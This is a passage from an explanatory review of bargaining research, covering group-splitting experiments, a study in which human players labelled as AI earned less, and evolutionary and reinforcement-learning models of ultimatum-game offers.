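As players gained experience, they largely gave up uneven three-way splits. Someone was left with nothing for 46% of the paid time in the first ten games and for 66% in the last ten. The average duration of an equal three-way split (4–4–4) rose from 3.7 to 6.3 seconds. Even splits between two players were more common overall than 4–4–4, but they can occur in three ways, depending on who is left out, and each took up about 10% of the time, half as much as 4–4–4.

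Most moves followed short-term gain. Tremewan and Vanberg find evidence that both fairness and risk aversion help sustain the three-way split. A player who leaves it for 6 points a second may get nothing a few seconds later, so even a selfish player could prefer a steady 4. They also find that loyalty sometimes kept a pair together. A snapshot of such a game overstates the harm of exclusion, because the player left out can immediately bid for a place again. Even so, earnings in the one game that counted for payment ranged from nothing to 24.50 euros, with an average of 12.

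### Equal splits as a response to difficulty

Fairness, fear of refusal and confusion would all lead to generous offers. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, give an example of how hard it can be to work out what to offer. Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob if her proposal fails, then Carol. If all three proposals fail, each receives a fallback payoff, say 0.10 for Alice, 0.20 for Bob and 0.30 for Carol.

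Alice can keep the whole dollar in the first round, even though Carol has the best fallback and makes the last proposal. In the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 0.10, because Bob's costs 0.20, and keep 0.90. Bob can foresee this in the second round, so he would buy Alice's vote for 0.10 rather than Carol's for 0.90. He would keep 0.90 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore gains nothing by rejecting Alice's first-round proposal, so Alice gets her vote without giving her anything.

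Agranov and colleagues had students at two Californian universities play majority games of one, two and three rounds. They call a player weak if theory implies that the player should accept a small share. They count a split as equal if the shares within the coalition differ by no more than 5% of the prize. The table shows the proposals at Caltech, whose students tend to be very good at mathematics.

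| Length of game | Proposals that include one partner | Proposer's average share with a weak partner | Equal splits among proposals to a weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 86% | 77% | 9% |
| Two rounds | About the same | 69% | 7% |
| Three rounds | 77% | Just over 50% | 62% |

At the University of California, Irvine, proposers in one-round games kept 70% on average when they included a weak partner, and 12% of those proposals were equal. In three-round games where everyone knew the order of proposers, they kept 52%, and up to 90% of the proposals were equal. Proposers in the three-round games also lost track of who was weak, and only 54% of their offers to a single partner went to the weak player, about what chance would produce.

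The same kind of student split the money much more equally as the game grew longer, which a fixed taste for fairness can't explain. In one-round games, students voted according to their own share and showed no sign of caring about inequality, but in three-round games inequality affected their votes at both universities. Given how people voted, offering a weak partner an equal split was close to the most profitable thing a proposer could do. Players who can't tell what their vote is worth seem to fall back on equality as a standard, and proposers have to respect it.

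The evidence on game length is mixed, however. As Agranov and colleagues note, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) found less equal outcomes in a two-round game between two players than in a one-round game. The greater equality in Agranov's experiment was also mostly between the proposer and one partner. At Caltech, 77% of proposals in the hardest games still included only one partner.

### The same people under an AI label

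In all the experiments so far, participants knew they were bargaining with people. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, told some participants that they faced AI, although every player was human. The players behind both labels came from the same pool and followed the same rules, so any difference in earnings between the labels comes from how people treat a player they think is an AI.

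The analysis covers 2,234 people from 776 groups of three, recruited online in the United States. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. As in the Vienna experiment, players moved around a triangular grid, where each cell stood for a way to divide 12 points among the three. When at least two players stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal became final and the round ended. A player outside the deal got nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

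The screen labeled each opponent as Human or AI but did not show players their own label. Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents trained on human play. The others read that some people might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. Godazgar and colleagues registered five predictions before the experiment, including that players labeled AI would earn less and that the gap would be smaller when the AI acted for a person.

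In groups with both labels, AI-labelled players earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by Human-labelled players. The statistical model gives a gap of 15 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 19. The gap was larger when two of the three players carried the Human label (22 pence) than when two carried the AI label (12 pence). It remained when comparing players who faced the same combination of opponents. In groups where everyone had the same label, average earnings were similar, at 80.5 pence for all-Human groups and 76.8 for all-AI groups.

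AI-labelled players took part in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for Human-labelled players. When included, they earned 87.3 pence, compared with 99.6 pence for Human-labelled players. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the total earnings gap to these worse terms and 29% to exclusion. AI-labelled players would earn about 4 pence more a round if they were included as often as Human-labelled players, and about 10 pence more if they instead got the same terms when included. The split is descriptive, because who gets into a deal and what they get there depend on each other.

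This differs from an experiment with the same bargaining rules by Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues (2024), in which women earned less than men mainly because others left them out. Godazgar and colleagues conclude from the contrast that a safeguard that only checks who takes part in a decision can miss large differences in what participants receive. AI-labelled players earned about 12 pence less even in deals that all three players accepted. Such deals made up 58% of those that Godazgar and colleagues could trace from first move to last, although two players could have taken everything without the third.

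The disadvantage was already visible in the opening offers. When Human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the Human 3.3 of the 12 points and the AI 2.4. AI-labelled players, who didn't know their own label, made similar offers of 3.2 to the Human and 2.6 to the AI. When Human-labelled players could pair up with either kind of opponent, 63% of their two-player deals were with the other Human. For AI-labelled players in the same position, the figure was 53%, which is statistically compatible with no preference.

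AI-labelled players were in fewer deals, and those who paired up with them kept 5.4 points on average, compared with 5.3 when the partner had the Human label, a difference that could easily be chance. An expectation that an AI would accept less doesn't by itself explain the fewer deals, because a proposer who cares only about money should then seek out AI partners. Low offers may have led to refusals, because the people behind the AI label judged them by ordinary human standards, and the refusals may then have led to deals without them. People may also have cared less about treating an AI fairly or preferred to deal with other people. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

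Describing the AI as someone's delegate made little difference to the gap, which was 16.0 pence for independent agents and 14.8 pence for delegates. The data rule out an increase of about 7 pence from delegation but narrowly fail to rule out a decrease of that size. A person who sends an AI to bargain might therefore receive less because of how others see the AI, even if it bargains exactly as that person would.

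Dropouts and exclusions weaken the sample. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group, 21% dropped out early through timeouts, the comprehension quiz or choosing to leave, and others left later. Godazgar and colleagues do not break these losses down by label, so it is unclear whether players with one label left more often than those with the other. They also removed 84 people who could not correctly name their opponents' labels at the end, which leaves a group that paid attention to the labels. Only 9% of those who remained said they had doubted that the AI players were real.

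The most important limitation is that no AI took part. The study can't show what offers an AI would make or refuse, or whether it would join a deal that leaves someone out. By the exclusion inequality, an AI that accepted very small shares could be a welcome third partner where a person would demand too much, and one that held out for half could be left out more often than anyone in this experiment. The steady gap over ten rounds also doesn't show that people would keep treating real AI agents this way, because the players labelled as AI behaved like people throughout. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* that people's choice of partner shifted towards the AI with experience.

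## What offers emerge when agents copy more successful peers?

Copying successful peers should lower acceptance thresholds, and offers with them, because a responder who accepts every offer never earns less than one who refuses some, and often earns more. Yet many models of copying end with offers of 20% of the surplus, or even close to half. Each of these models adds a feature that keeps responders who refuse low offers from becoming rare, and in most of them the high offers disappear without that feature.

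### How copying changes a population

Suppose that a large population of proposers plays against a large population of responders. Let $x_i$ be the share of proposers who make offer *i*, $\pi_i$ their average payoff against the current responders, and $\bar{\pi}$ the average payoff of all proposers. The replicator equation then reads

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}).$$

If half the proposers earn 0.8 and the other half earn 0.5, the average is 0.65, and the higher-earning strategy initially gains 0.5 × 0.15, or 7.5 percentage points, per unit of time. Responders follow the same equation with their own payoffs. As Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Evolutionary game theory*, the equation assumes a very large, freely mixing population and no mutation, so a strategy that nobody uses never appears. They conclude, in a review mostly about cooperation, that changing such details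 can qualitatively change the outcome.

Simulations of smaller populations usually follow individual agents. In the pairwise copying rule, an agent adopts another's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}.$$

$\beta$ is the selection strength. An agent that earns 0.5 and meets one that earns 0.8 copies it 57% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 95% if $\beta$ is 10. At $\beta = 0$, payoffs don't matter and the agent copies half the time. Agents can also copy someone who earns less, though they rarely do when $\beta$ is high. The replicator equation approximates this rule well only when $\beta$ is small.

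### A game with offers of 0.2 or 0.5

A small ultimatum game can show how copying affects offers. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.2 of a surplus of 1. All responders accept 0.5, but some, the rejecters, refuse 0.2. Let *x* be the share of proposers who offer 0.5 and *r* the share of responders who are rejecters.

A high offer always leaves the proposer with 0.5. A low offer leaves 0.8 if the responder accepts, which happens with probability $1 - r$. The high offer therefore earns more when

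$$0.5 > 0.8(1 - r), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad r > 0.375.$$

Rejecters and accepters earn the same from high offers. From low offers, accepters get 0.2 and rejecters get nothing, so being a rejecter costs $0.2(1 - x)$ per game on average. This is 0.1 when half the offers are low, but only 0.002 when 1% are. Putting these differences into the replicator equation gives

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(0.8r - 0.3), \qquad \dot{r} = -0.2\,r(1-r)(1-x).$$

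The share of rejecters can only fall, but where the population ends up depends on how quickly proposers switch to high offers. If half of each population starts with each strategy, high offers first spread from 50% to 57% of proposers. By then only 37.5% of responders are rejecters, so low offers begin to pay better and high offers die out. If 70% of responders start as rejecters, all proposers switch to high offers while 53% of responders are still rejecters. Rejecters then earn as much as other responders, because there are no low offers to refuse, and copying stops.

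That second outcome is fragile. If a few proposers occasionally try a low offer, each attempt gives accepters a slight advantage over rejecters, and nothing offsets it. The rejecters' share falls towards 37.5%, and soon afterwards low offers take over. Selection alone therefore leads to low offers as long as some proposers keep trying them.

Noise among responders can prevent this. Suppose that some agents switch to a randomly chosen strategy whatever it earns, at a rate $\varepsilon_P$ for proposers and $\varepsilon_R$ for responders:

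$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(0.8r - 0.3) + \varepsilon_P\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right), \qquad \dot{r} = -0.2\,r(1-r)(1-x) + \varepsilon_R\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - r\right).$$

Noise among proposers keeps some low offers in circulation, which gradually reduces the share of responders who reject them. Noise among responders moves that share towards a half, which is above 37.5%. When both noise rates are small, high offers can last only if responders are at least $4 + \sqrt{15}$, or about 7.9, times as noisy as proposers. With equal noise, low offers take over. With $\varepsilon_P$ at 0.001 and $\varepsilon_R$ at 0.01, for example, a population that starts near high offers stays there, with more than 99% of offers high and about 47% of responders who would refuse a low one.

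### Why responders might be noisier

This way of analysing the game comes from *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995). Their low offer was a quarter of the surplus instead of a fifth, and high offers required a noise ratio of $3 + 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.8. They also computed outcomes for a larger game in which proposers could offer anything from 1 to 40 units out of 40 and responders could set any threshold in the same range. All strategies were equally common at the start, and noisy agents picked among them with equal probability.

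| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least ten times as high | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| A tenth | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth or less | 1 |

Equal noise sustains an offer of 7 here but nothing above the minimum in the two-offer game, probably because proposers in the larger game can lower their offers in small steps. A proposer who drops from 7 to 6 keeps 34 instead of 33, so it loses if as few as 3% of responders refuse a 6. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that a two-offer game studied separately is a poor guide to the full game, and identifies a separate small game inside the full one for each equilibrium with offers above the minimum.

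Gale and colleagues explain why responders would be noisier than proposers by assuming that agents take less care when less is at stake. When nearly all offers are tiny, a responder's choice hardly affects its earnings, while a proposer can still lose almost everything by offering too little. They ran 16 further calculations in which each population's noise fell as the difference between its best and worst payoffs grew. Responders ended up two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and the final offer was 9 every time.

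The final offer depends on where the population starts. With this kind of noise, it ended at 3 if all responders began with a threshold of 3, and almost always at 10 if offers and thresholds both began at 10 or more. Gale and colleagues think that people bring fairly high demands to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where proposers have less power than in the ultimatum game. A population without such habits could settle on much lower offers.

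Final offers also depend on how noisy agents choose. Offers fell below 20% when noisy responders more often picked thresholds near zero. Making up to 95% of noisy agents choose an even split had almost no effect, because responders who insist on half earn too little for others to copy them. Gale and colleagues warn against attaching much importance to the 20% figure.

For generous offers to last, responders must also change gradually when payoffs differ slightly. If they all switched at once to whatever currently pays best, a single stray low offer would eliminate the rejecters. Offers in these calculations always reached about 20% quickly, and when there was too little noise among responders, they fell to the minimum only later, so a simulation that stops early can show generous offers that would not have lasted. Gale and colleagues expect random shocks to bring even the lasting cases down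 to the minimum over an extremely long time.

### Fairness from random newcomers

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue that the high offers in Gale's model come more from a bias in the mutations than from how little an agent loses by refusing. A noisy agent picks its threshold at random from 0 to 1, so the average pick is 0.5. If the rest of the population has a threshold of 0.1, nine out of ten of these newcomers will demand more than the rest. When Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced the random picks with small steps up or down from an agent's current strategy, it took much higher mutation rates to reach the same average offers.

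They raise the same objection to a model by Rand and colleagues (2013), which relies on random drift in a finite population. Each of 100 agents has an offer and a threshold, and plays every other agent once in each role. One agent dies at random, and its replacement copies a survivor or, occasionally, picks an offer and a threshold at random. A survivor's chance of being copied is proportional to $e^{w\pi}$, where $\pi$ is its average payoff and *w* is the selection strength. If *w* is 0.001, an agent that earns 0.8 is only 0.03% more likely to be copied than one that earns 0.5, so strategies that earn less can spread by chance.

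In this model, average offers and thresholds rise from near zero to 0.5 as selection weakens. They reach 0.5, the middle of the range, when payoffs have no influence. Because the model can produce any average between zero and 0.5 with the right value of *w*, matching the average offer in an experiment is weak evidence for it. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let strategies change only by steps of up to 0.1, selection had to be even weaker to produce the same averages.

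With small steps and fairly strong selection, proposers offer clearly more than the average threshold, because a proposer who offers slightly too little loses the large share they would have kept, while a responder who demands slightly too much loses only the small offer. This raises offers somewhat, but not to the level that people typically offer.

The averages also don't show how the population behaves at any given moment. In a run with *w* and the mutation rate both at 0.001, nearly all agents used the same strategy most of the time, but that strategy changed over the run and covered the entire range. The average threshold was above the average offer almost half the time, so most offers would have failed for long periods. Experiments with people find much more variation within a population and much less between populations.

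Explanations in which refusing low offers is never an advantage have a more general problem. If refusing never helps, noise may keep high thresholds in existence, but lower ones should always be more common. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which responders stated in advance what they would accept, and found fewer thresholds below 0.25 than between 0.25 and 0.5. They conclude that no model can explain people's refusals unless refusing sometimes brings a benefit. This is a strong argument against noise and drift as accounts of human behaviour, but it doesn't rule them out for software agents, whose developers may well have them explore at random across the full range of offers.

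*Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* describes a similar sensitivity in other models. According to that paper, gradual adaptation without restrictions leads to the lowest offers, but Robert Seymour's replicator model with mutations can end at offers far from the lowest, depending on how often mutations occur and what form they take.

### When a reputation makes refusal pay

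A responder can gain from refusing low offers if proposers know beforehand that the responder will refuse them. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) built a model on this idea. As Akdeniz and van Veelen describe it, a responder who refuses an offer still loses that offer, but one who accepts less than others do may also receive lower offers if proposers can find out how little the responder will accept.

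The game with offers of 0.2 and 0.5 shows how much proposers need to know. Suppose that with probability *k* a proposer learns whether the responder is a rejecter, and then offers the least that this responder will accept. Otherwise it makes its usual offer. A known rejecter gets 0.5 and a known accepter gets 0.2, so being a rejecter brings an extra 0.3 in these games. In the remaining games it costs $0.2(1 - x)$, as before. Rejecters earn more than accepters when

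$$0.3k > 0.2(1-k)(1-x).$$

If every uninformed proposer makes low offers, *x* is zero and the condition becomes *k* > 0.4. Rejecters then spread, and once they exceed 37.5% of responders, uninformed proposers also do better with high offers. Far less information is enough if high offers are already common. With *k* at 0.1, rejecters have the advantage as long as fewer than 17% of uninformed proposers make low offers.
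Information this rare can therefore protect high offers against occasional low ones, but it can't establish high offers in a population where low offers are the norm.

When *k* is zero, the advantage disappears and the population again relies on noise. Akdeniz and van Veelen found the same connection in their own version of the reputation model, which becomes their small-step version of Rand's model when responders can't commit to refusing.

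The calculation also assumes that reputations are accurate. A responder who was known as a rejecter but secretly accepted low offers would get 0.5 from informed proposers and 0.2 from uninformed proposers who offered it. Others would copy this bluff, real refusals would become rare, and uninformed proposers would return to low offers. So the mechanism works only if refusals are visible or something else binds responders to their thresholds.

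### Neighbours on a grid

Fair offers do not require reputation if agents bargain with and copy only their neighbours. In *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) placed agents on a square grid, where each played its four nearest neighbours in both roles. Neighbours then compared payoffs under the pairwise copying rule with a selection strength of 10.

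To see why location matters, suppose one group of agents offers 0.2 and accepts 0.2 or more, and another offers 0.4 and accepts 0.4 or more. When two agents meet, each proposes once. If they are of the same kind, both deals go through and each agent earns 1 in total. If they are of different kinds, only the offer of 0.4 succeeds, so the fairer agent earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.4.

In a large mixed population, a rare fairer agent almost always meets less fair agents and earns 0.6 per meeting, while the majority earn nearly 1, so the fairer strategy dies out. But on a straight border between two clusters, every agent has three neighbours of its own kind and one of the other, so the fairer agent earns 3.6 in total and its rival 3.4. With a selection strength of 10, the fairer strategy wins a comparison between the two 88% of the time, so its cluster tends to grow. The advantage disappears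 at an offer of 0.5 and reverses above it, which makes an even split the natural end point.

The simulations came close to that end point only when agents had many offers and thresholds to choose from. The table shows the strategy that usually took over the grid, with each offer and threshold given as the midpoint of its interval.

| Number of levels for offers and thresholds | Winning offer | Winning threshold |
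|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

With only three or five levels, two strategies survived side by side. Both had the lowest possible threshold, and one also made the lowest possible offer. A study that gives agents only a few possible offers may therefore miss the effect of neighbourhoods entirely.

Contact doesn't have to be entirely local. When Szolnoki and colleagues redirected 10% of the links to random agents elsewhere, the main results held. When everyone could meet everyone, the high offers disappeared. The surviving strategies offered less than half and demanded more than half, so no deals were made. All agents then earned zero, so they had no reason to copy one strategy over another. Mutations in this model were also too small to bring back the more accommodating strategies that had died out. Removing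 a source of fairness can therefore lead to failed deals as well as low offers.

### Meeting the same partner again

In one-off games, an agent can't refuse a low offer to get a better one later. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, let the same proposer and responder play repeatedly. In each round, the proposer offered either 0.5 (high) or 0.05 (low) while the responder simultaneously demanded one of the same amounts. Another round followed with probability $\delta$, which acts as a discount factor. Agents could always choose high, always choose low, copy the partner's previous choice, or do the opposite. All started high except those that always chose low.

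Suppose that responders copy the previous offer. A proposer that also copies its partner earns 0.5 in every round, since both start high and stay there. A proposer that always offers 0.05 earns nothing in the first round, but the responder then lowers its demand, and the proposer keeps 0.95 from the second round onwards. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, its average is $0.95\delta$. It does better than the fair proposer when

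$$0.95\delta > 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta > 0.53.$$

This corresponds to games that last a little over two rounds on average. In longer games, responders who adapt to the proposer lose out, because a proposer who gets many low offers accepted loses little from one refusal. Responders who demand 0.5 every time remain effective in games of any length if proposers copy their demands, since a proposer who always offers 0.05 never gets a deal with them.

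Mandal and colleagues also simulated the long run with random mutations, starting from populations in which everyone chose low. Under moderate or strong selection, fair play was less common in longer games and in larger populations. With 50 agents in each role, fair combinations dominated when $\delta$ was 0.3, but unfair ones were much more frequent when it was 0.9. No fair combination could resist every kind of unfair newcomer, and in an infinite population the combination in which everyone always chooses low was stable.

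Oddly, the fairest results came from the shortest games. At the lowest $\delta$ tested, 0.03, almost every game ended after one round, so repetition is unlikely to explain the fairness. But three of the four strategies start high, so a proposer and a responder picked at random would both choose high in the first round 56% of the time. The set of available strategies probably accounts for some of the fairness, much as random newcomers do in the models of Gale and Rand. Mandal and colleagues confirm that a single round by itself favours low offers.

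### When a refusal restores the surplus

The surplus can also depend on past deals. In Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026), *Stochastic ultimatum game*, the proposer owns a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish, and needs the responder's help to harvest it. The resource is either abundant, with a surplus of 1 per round, or depleted, with a smaller surplus *n*. Every deal made while the resource is abundant depletes it. The offers are again 0.5 and 0.05, but the responder now moves after the proposer.

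If the resource regrows quickly, it recovers after one round whatever the agents do. Fair play was common in this case and varied little with population size or the length of the game. If the resource regrows slowly, it recovers only after a round without a deal. Refusing an offer then restores the surplus for both sides, which it doesn't do in the ordinary ultimatum game.

In large populations with long games and slow regrowth, Patra and colleagues found a recurring cycle. While the resource was depleted, proposers offered little, responders demanded half, and the deal failed. The resource then recovered, the agents split the larger surplus equally, and the cycle began again. Each agent averages 0.25 per round in this cycle. If they instead split the depleted surplus, n, equally in every round, each would get 0.5*n, so the failed rounds benefit both only when the depleted surplus is less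 than half the full one. Even when every deal in the cycle is an even split, both agents get nothing in half the rounds, and a study that recorded only accepted offers would miss this.

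## What offers emerge when agents learn from their own rewards?

In ultimatum games, agents that learn from their own rewards have ended up making offers that range from a tiny share to an even split. The clearest even splits come from agents that play with the same partner repeatedly, remember the last round and give weight to later rewards. Without these conditions, agents often learn to make low offers, though this can take a very long time.

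### Repeating what paid off

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, studied one of the simplest rules of this kind. An agent has a positive number for each strategy, called its propensity, and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to these numbers. After each round, it adds its payoff *x* to the propensity of the strategy *k* that it used:

$$q_k(t+1) = q_k(t) + x, \qquad p_k(t) = \frac{q_k(t)}{\sum_j q_j(t)}.$$

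In a simplified ultimatum game, the proposer offers between 1 and 9 units out of 10, and the responder chooses an acceptance threshold in the same range. Each agent's initial propensities add up to 10.

Under this rule, responders learn to accept small offers more slowly than proposers learn to stop making them. Suppose each agent has a strategy with a propensity of 2 out of a total of 10, so it uses that strategy 20% of the time. If the proposer's strategy is to offer 5 and the responder accepts, the propensity rises to 7 out of 15, and the proposer will use the strategy 47% of the time. If the responder's strategy is to accept anything and it receives an offer of 1, the propensity rises to only 3 out of 11, or 27%. A refused offer adds nothing to either agent's propensities. Proposers therefore move quickly towards offers that responders accept, and once they rarely offer 1, responders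 have few chances to learn to accept it. Gale and colleagues had to assume that responders are noisier because they have less at stake, whereas here a similar imbalance follows from the size of the payoffs.

The rule has more in common with copying than it may seem. Let *p* be the probability of one of two strategies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ their average payoffs, and *S* the sum of the agent's propensities. Using the first strategy raises *p* by about $(1-p)\pi_1/S$ on average, and using the second lowers it by about $p\,\pi_2/S$. The average change per round is therefore

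$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)}{S}.$$

Apart from the division by *S*, this is the replicator equation for two strategies. On average, learning from one's own rewards pushes behaviour in the same direction as copying, so it does not by itself favour higher offers than copying does. The main differences are that a single agent's path depends heavily on early luck and that learning slows as *S* grows.

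Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds for each of several versions of the rule, always with the same two agents and random initial propensities. In the cutoff version, an agent permanently abandons any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. In the forgetting version, all propensities shrink by 0.1% each round, and 5% of each payoff goes to neighbouring strategies, so that agents keep trying them. The table shows how many simulations ended with each offer as the most common.

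| Most common offer out of 10 | Cutoff | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 80 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 18 | 0 |

The average offer was about 4 with the cutoff and about 2 with forgetting. Offers chosen at random from 1 to 9 average 5, so 100,000 rounds of learning with the cutoff lowered the average by only 1. By then, an agent that earns 6 per round has propensities totalling about 600,000, and a payoff of 9 changes a probability by less than 0.002 percentage points. Forgetting keeps the total at about 1,000 times the average payoff, so responders continue to learn. In all five forgetting simulations that Roth and Erev ran for a million rounds, offers fell to the minimum of 1.

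Some proposers also stopped at offers higher than necessary. In one cutoff simulation, the proposer settled on offering 4 although the responder would very probably have accepted 2. The proposer had abandoned the lower offers before the responder learned to accept them.

Roth and Erev argue that the earlier rounds matter more for explaining human behaviour, since people played only ten rounds in the experiments the two considered. The different versions behave similarly until about round 10,000. In the four-city experiment by Roth and colleagues, the most common first-round offer was half in all four cities. By the tenth round it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but it was 40% in Israel, and Japan had peaks at 45% and 40%. Simulations that started from each country's observed behaviour diverged similarly. For software agents that may train for millions of rounds, however,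 the later results matter at least as much.

The same rule leads to an extreme outcome in another game, in which two players take turns contributing to a public good and only the larger contribution counts. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best by contributing 4 units, which leaves the first with $3.70 and the second with $0.42. In the median simulation, the first player's contribution was zero more than 90% of the time by round 300. People with full information about the payoffs also learned this within ten rounds.

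The difference probably comes from how much the first mover can earn by conceding. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose low offers fail can earn half the surplus with a more generous one. In the public-good game, a first player whose partner refuses to contribute can earn at most $0.42 by contributing instead, so it has little reason to change. The same rule reproduces both patterns, which is better evidence for it as a model of people than the ultimatum results alone would be.

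### Learning to accept each offer separately

Responders don't always learn slowly. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, gave the responder two scores for each possible offer, one for accepting it and one for refusing it. Each score was the average payoff from that action so far, starting from zero. Agents usually took the action with the highest score and occasionally tried another.

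Once such a responder has accepted an offer of 3, its score for accepting 3 is 3 and its score for refusing is still zero, so it nearly always accepts 3 from then on. Its usual choice depends only on which score is higher, so it learns to accept a small offer as quickly as a large one. With 63 units to divide and no memory of earlier rounds, proposers ended up offering less than 10 units, or 16%, in every run, though the exact offer varied.

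A proposer that learns this way can also adjust to a responder that doesn't learn. When the responder insisted on 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40. When the threshold changed every few thousand rounds, the proposer adjusted its offers to match. But when the threshold rotated between 40, 50 and 60 every round, the proposer always offered 60. This was the best single offer, because it was always accepted and left the proposer with 40. An offer of 50 would have been accepted two thirds of the time and left it with an average of 33, and an offer of 40 would have left it with an average of 20. A proposer that remembered the previous threshold could have matched each one and averaged 50.

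Zhong and colleagues then gave both agents a memory of the last round. Offers settled at 55 or 56, which they describe as cooperation emerging, but they had built much of this result into the responder. Whenever it accepted an offer, that offer became its next threshold, so it refused any lower offer in the next round. It used its scores to choose a threshold only after refusing an offer. The experiment shows that a proposer adapts to such a responder, but not that a responder would learn to behave this way.

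In another experiment, learners bargained with agents that always demanded 70, 50 or 30 for themselves, and types that earned more became more common over time. Agents that demanded 50 took over the fixed-demand population, and the learners also moved to even splits, which worked best with the partners available. By the end, the learners averaged 40 points per game and the agents that demanded 50 averaged 44, while the other types averaged about 20.

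### Agents that remember and look ahead

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, used Q-learning. Because each score takes in the best score in the next situation, weighted by the discount factor $\gamma$, a responder can learn from the later effects of a refusal. If the same situation, action and reward $\pi$ keep recurring, the score stops changing when

$$Q = (1-\alpha)Q + \alpha(\pi + \gamma Q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q = \frac{\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

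With a discount factor of 0.9, an even split in every round is therefore worth 0.5/0.1, or 5. The learning rate $\alpha$ affects how quickly the score approaches this value, but not the value itself.

Two agents took turns as proposer and responder, with a separate table of scores for each role. The proposer offered a low share, half, or a high share, and the responder simultaneously chose one of the same three amounts as its threshold. In the main simulations, the low share was 0.3 and the high share 0.8. The situation was the last round's offer and threshold, which gives nine combinations. Agents picked an action at random 1% of the time.

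Nearly all splits were even when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. Zheng and colleagues examined four combinations of these parameters in more detail, with agents choosing actions at random 10% of the time.

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Typical behaviour after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Even offers with even thresholds, or low offers with low thresholds |
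| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers with low thresholds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Frequent switching between even and low offers |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, and proposers offer almost at random |

With a discount factor of 0.1, a responder has little reason to reject a low offer now to get better ones later. With a learning rate of 0.9, each new experience replaces 90% of the old score, so one unusual round can overturn what the agent has learned.

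In the first phase of learning, agents abandon choices that fail to produce deals or that give too much away. High thresholds disappear first because they cause the most refusals. High offers then disappear because lower ones are now enough. After about 60,000 rounds, agents accept nearly every offer, and three combinations remain: an even offer with an even threshold, a low offer with a low threshold, and an even offer with a low threshold.

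The last of these does not last through the second phase. A responder with a low threshold gets 0.5 as long as the proposer is generous, so it has no incentive to change. Eventually the proposer tries a low offer, which the responder accepts, and keeps 0.7 instead of 0.5. The responder may then raise its threshold to an even split. If the proposer raises its offer to match, the pair usually settles on even splits. If it doesn't, the responder returns to accepting low offers. Each pattern reinforces itself, and once preferences have formed, occasional random actions rarely change them.

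### What a refusal is worth

A responder's incentive to hold out is easiest to see with a low offer of 0.2. Accepting it in every round is worth $0.2/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose that a single refusal makes the proposer switch to even splits for good. The responder then gets nothing now and 0.5 in every later round, which is worth $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing pays when

$$0.5\gamma > 0.2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma > 0.4.$$

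A low offer of 0.3 requires a discount factor above 0.6. This agrees with simulations in which even and low splits were about equally common with a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.12.

Proposers often gave way immediately, even though their scores changed slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, more than 70% of refused low offers led to an even split in the next round. Yet Zheng and colleagues calculate that when the discount factor is 0.9, one refusal lowers a low offer's score enough to make the proposer abandon it only if the learning rate is at least 0.8. Proposers could give way sooner because they remembered the refusal and had separate scores for that situation, so they didn't first have to unlearn their low offers.

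If the proposer holds out for *k* rounds before offering half, the responder gains by refusing a low offer *l* when $0.5\gamma^k > l$. Similarly, the proposer gains by waiting *k* rounds for the responder to accept *l* again, rather than offering half now, when $(1-l)\gamma^k > 0.5$. The table shows how long each side could hold out and still gain at a discount factor of 0.9, alongside the simulation results for that discount factor and a learning rate of 0.1.

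| Low offer | Longest useful wait for the responder | Longest useful wait for the proposer | Share of even offers and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 rounds | 5 rounds | Nearly all |
| 0.25 | 6 rounds | 3 rounds | About 80% |
| 0.45 | Breaks even after 1 round | None | About half |

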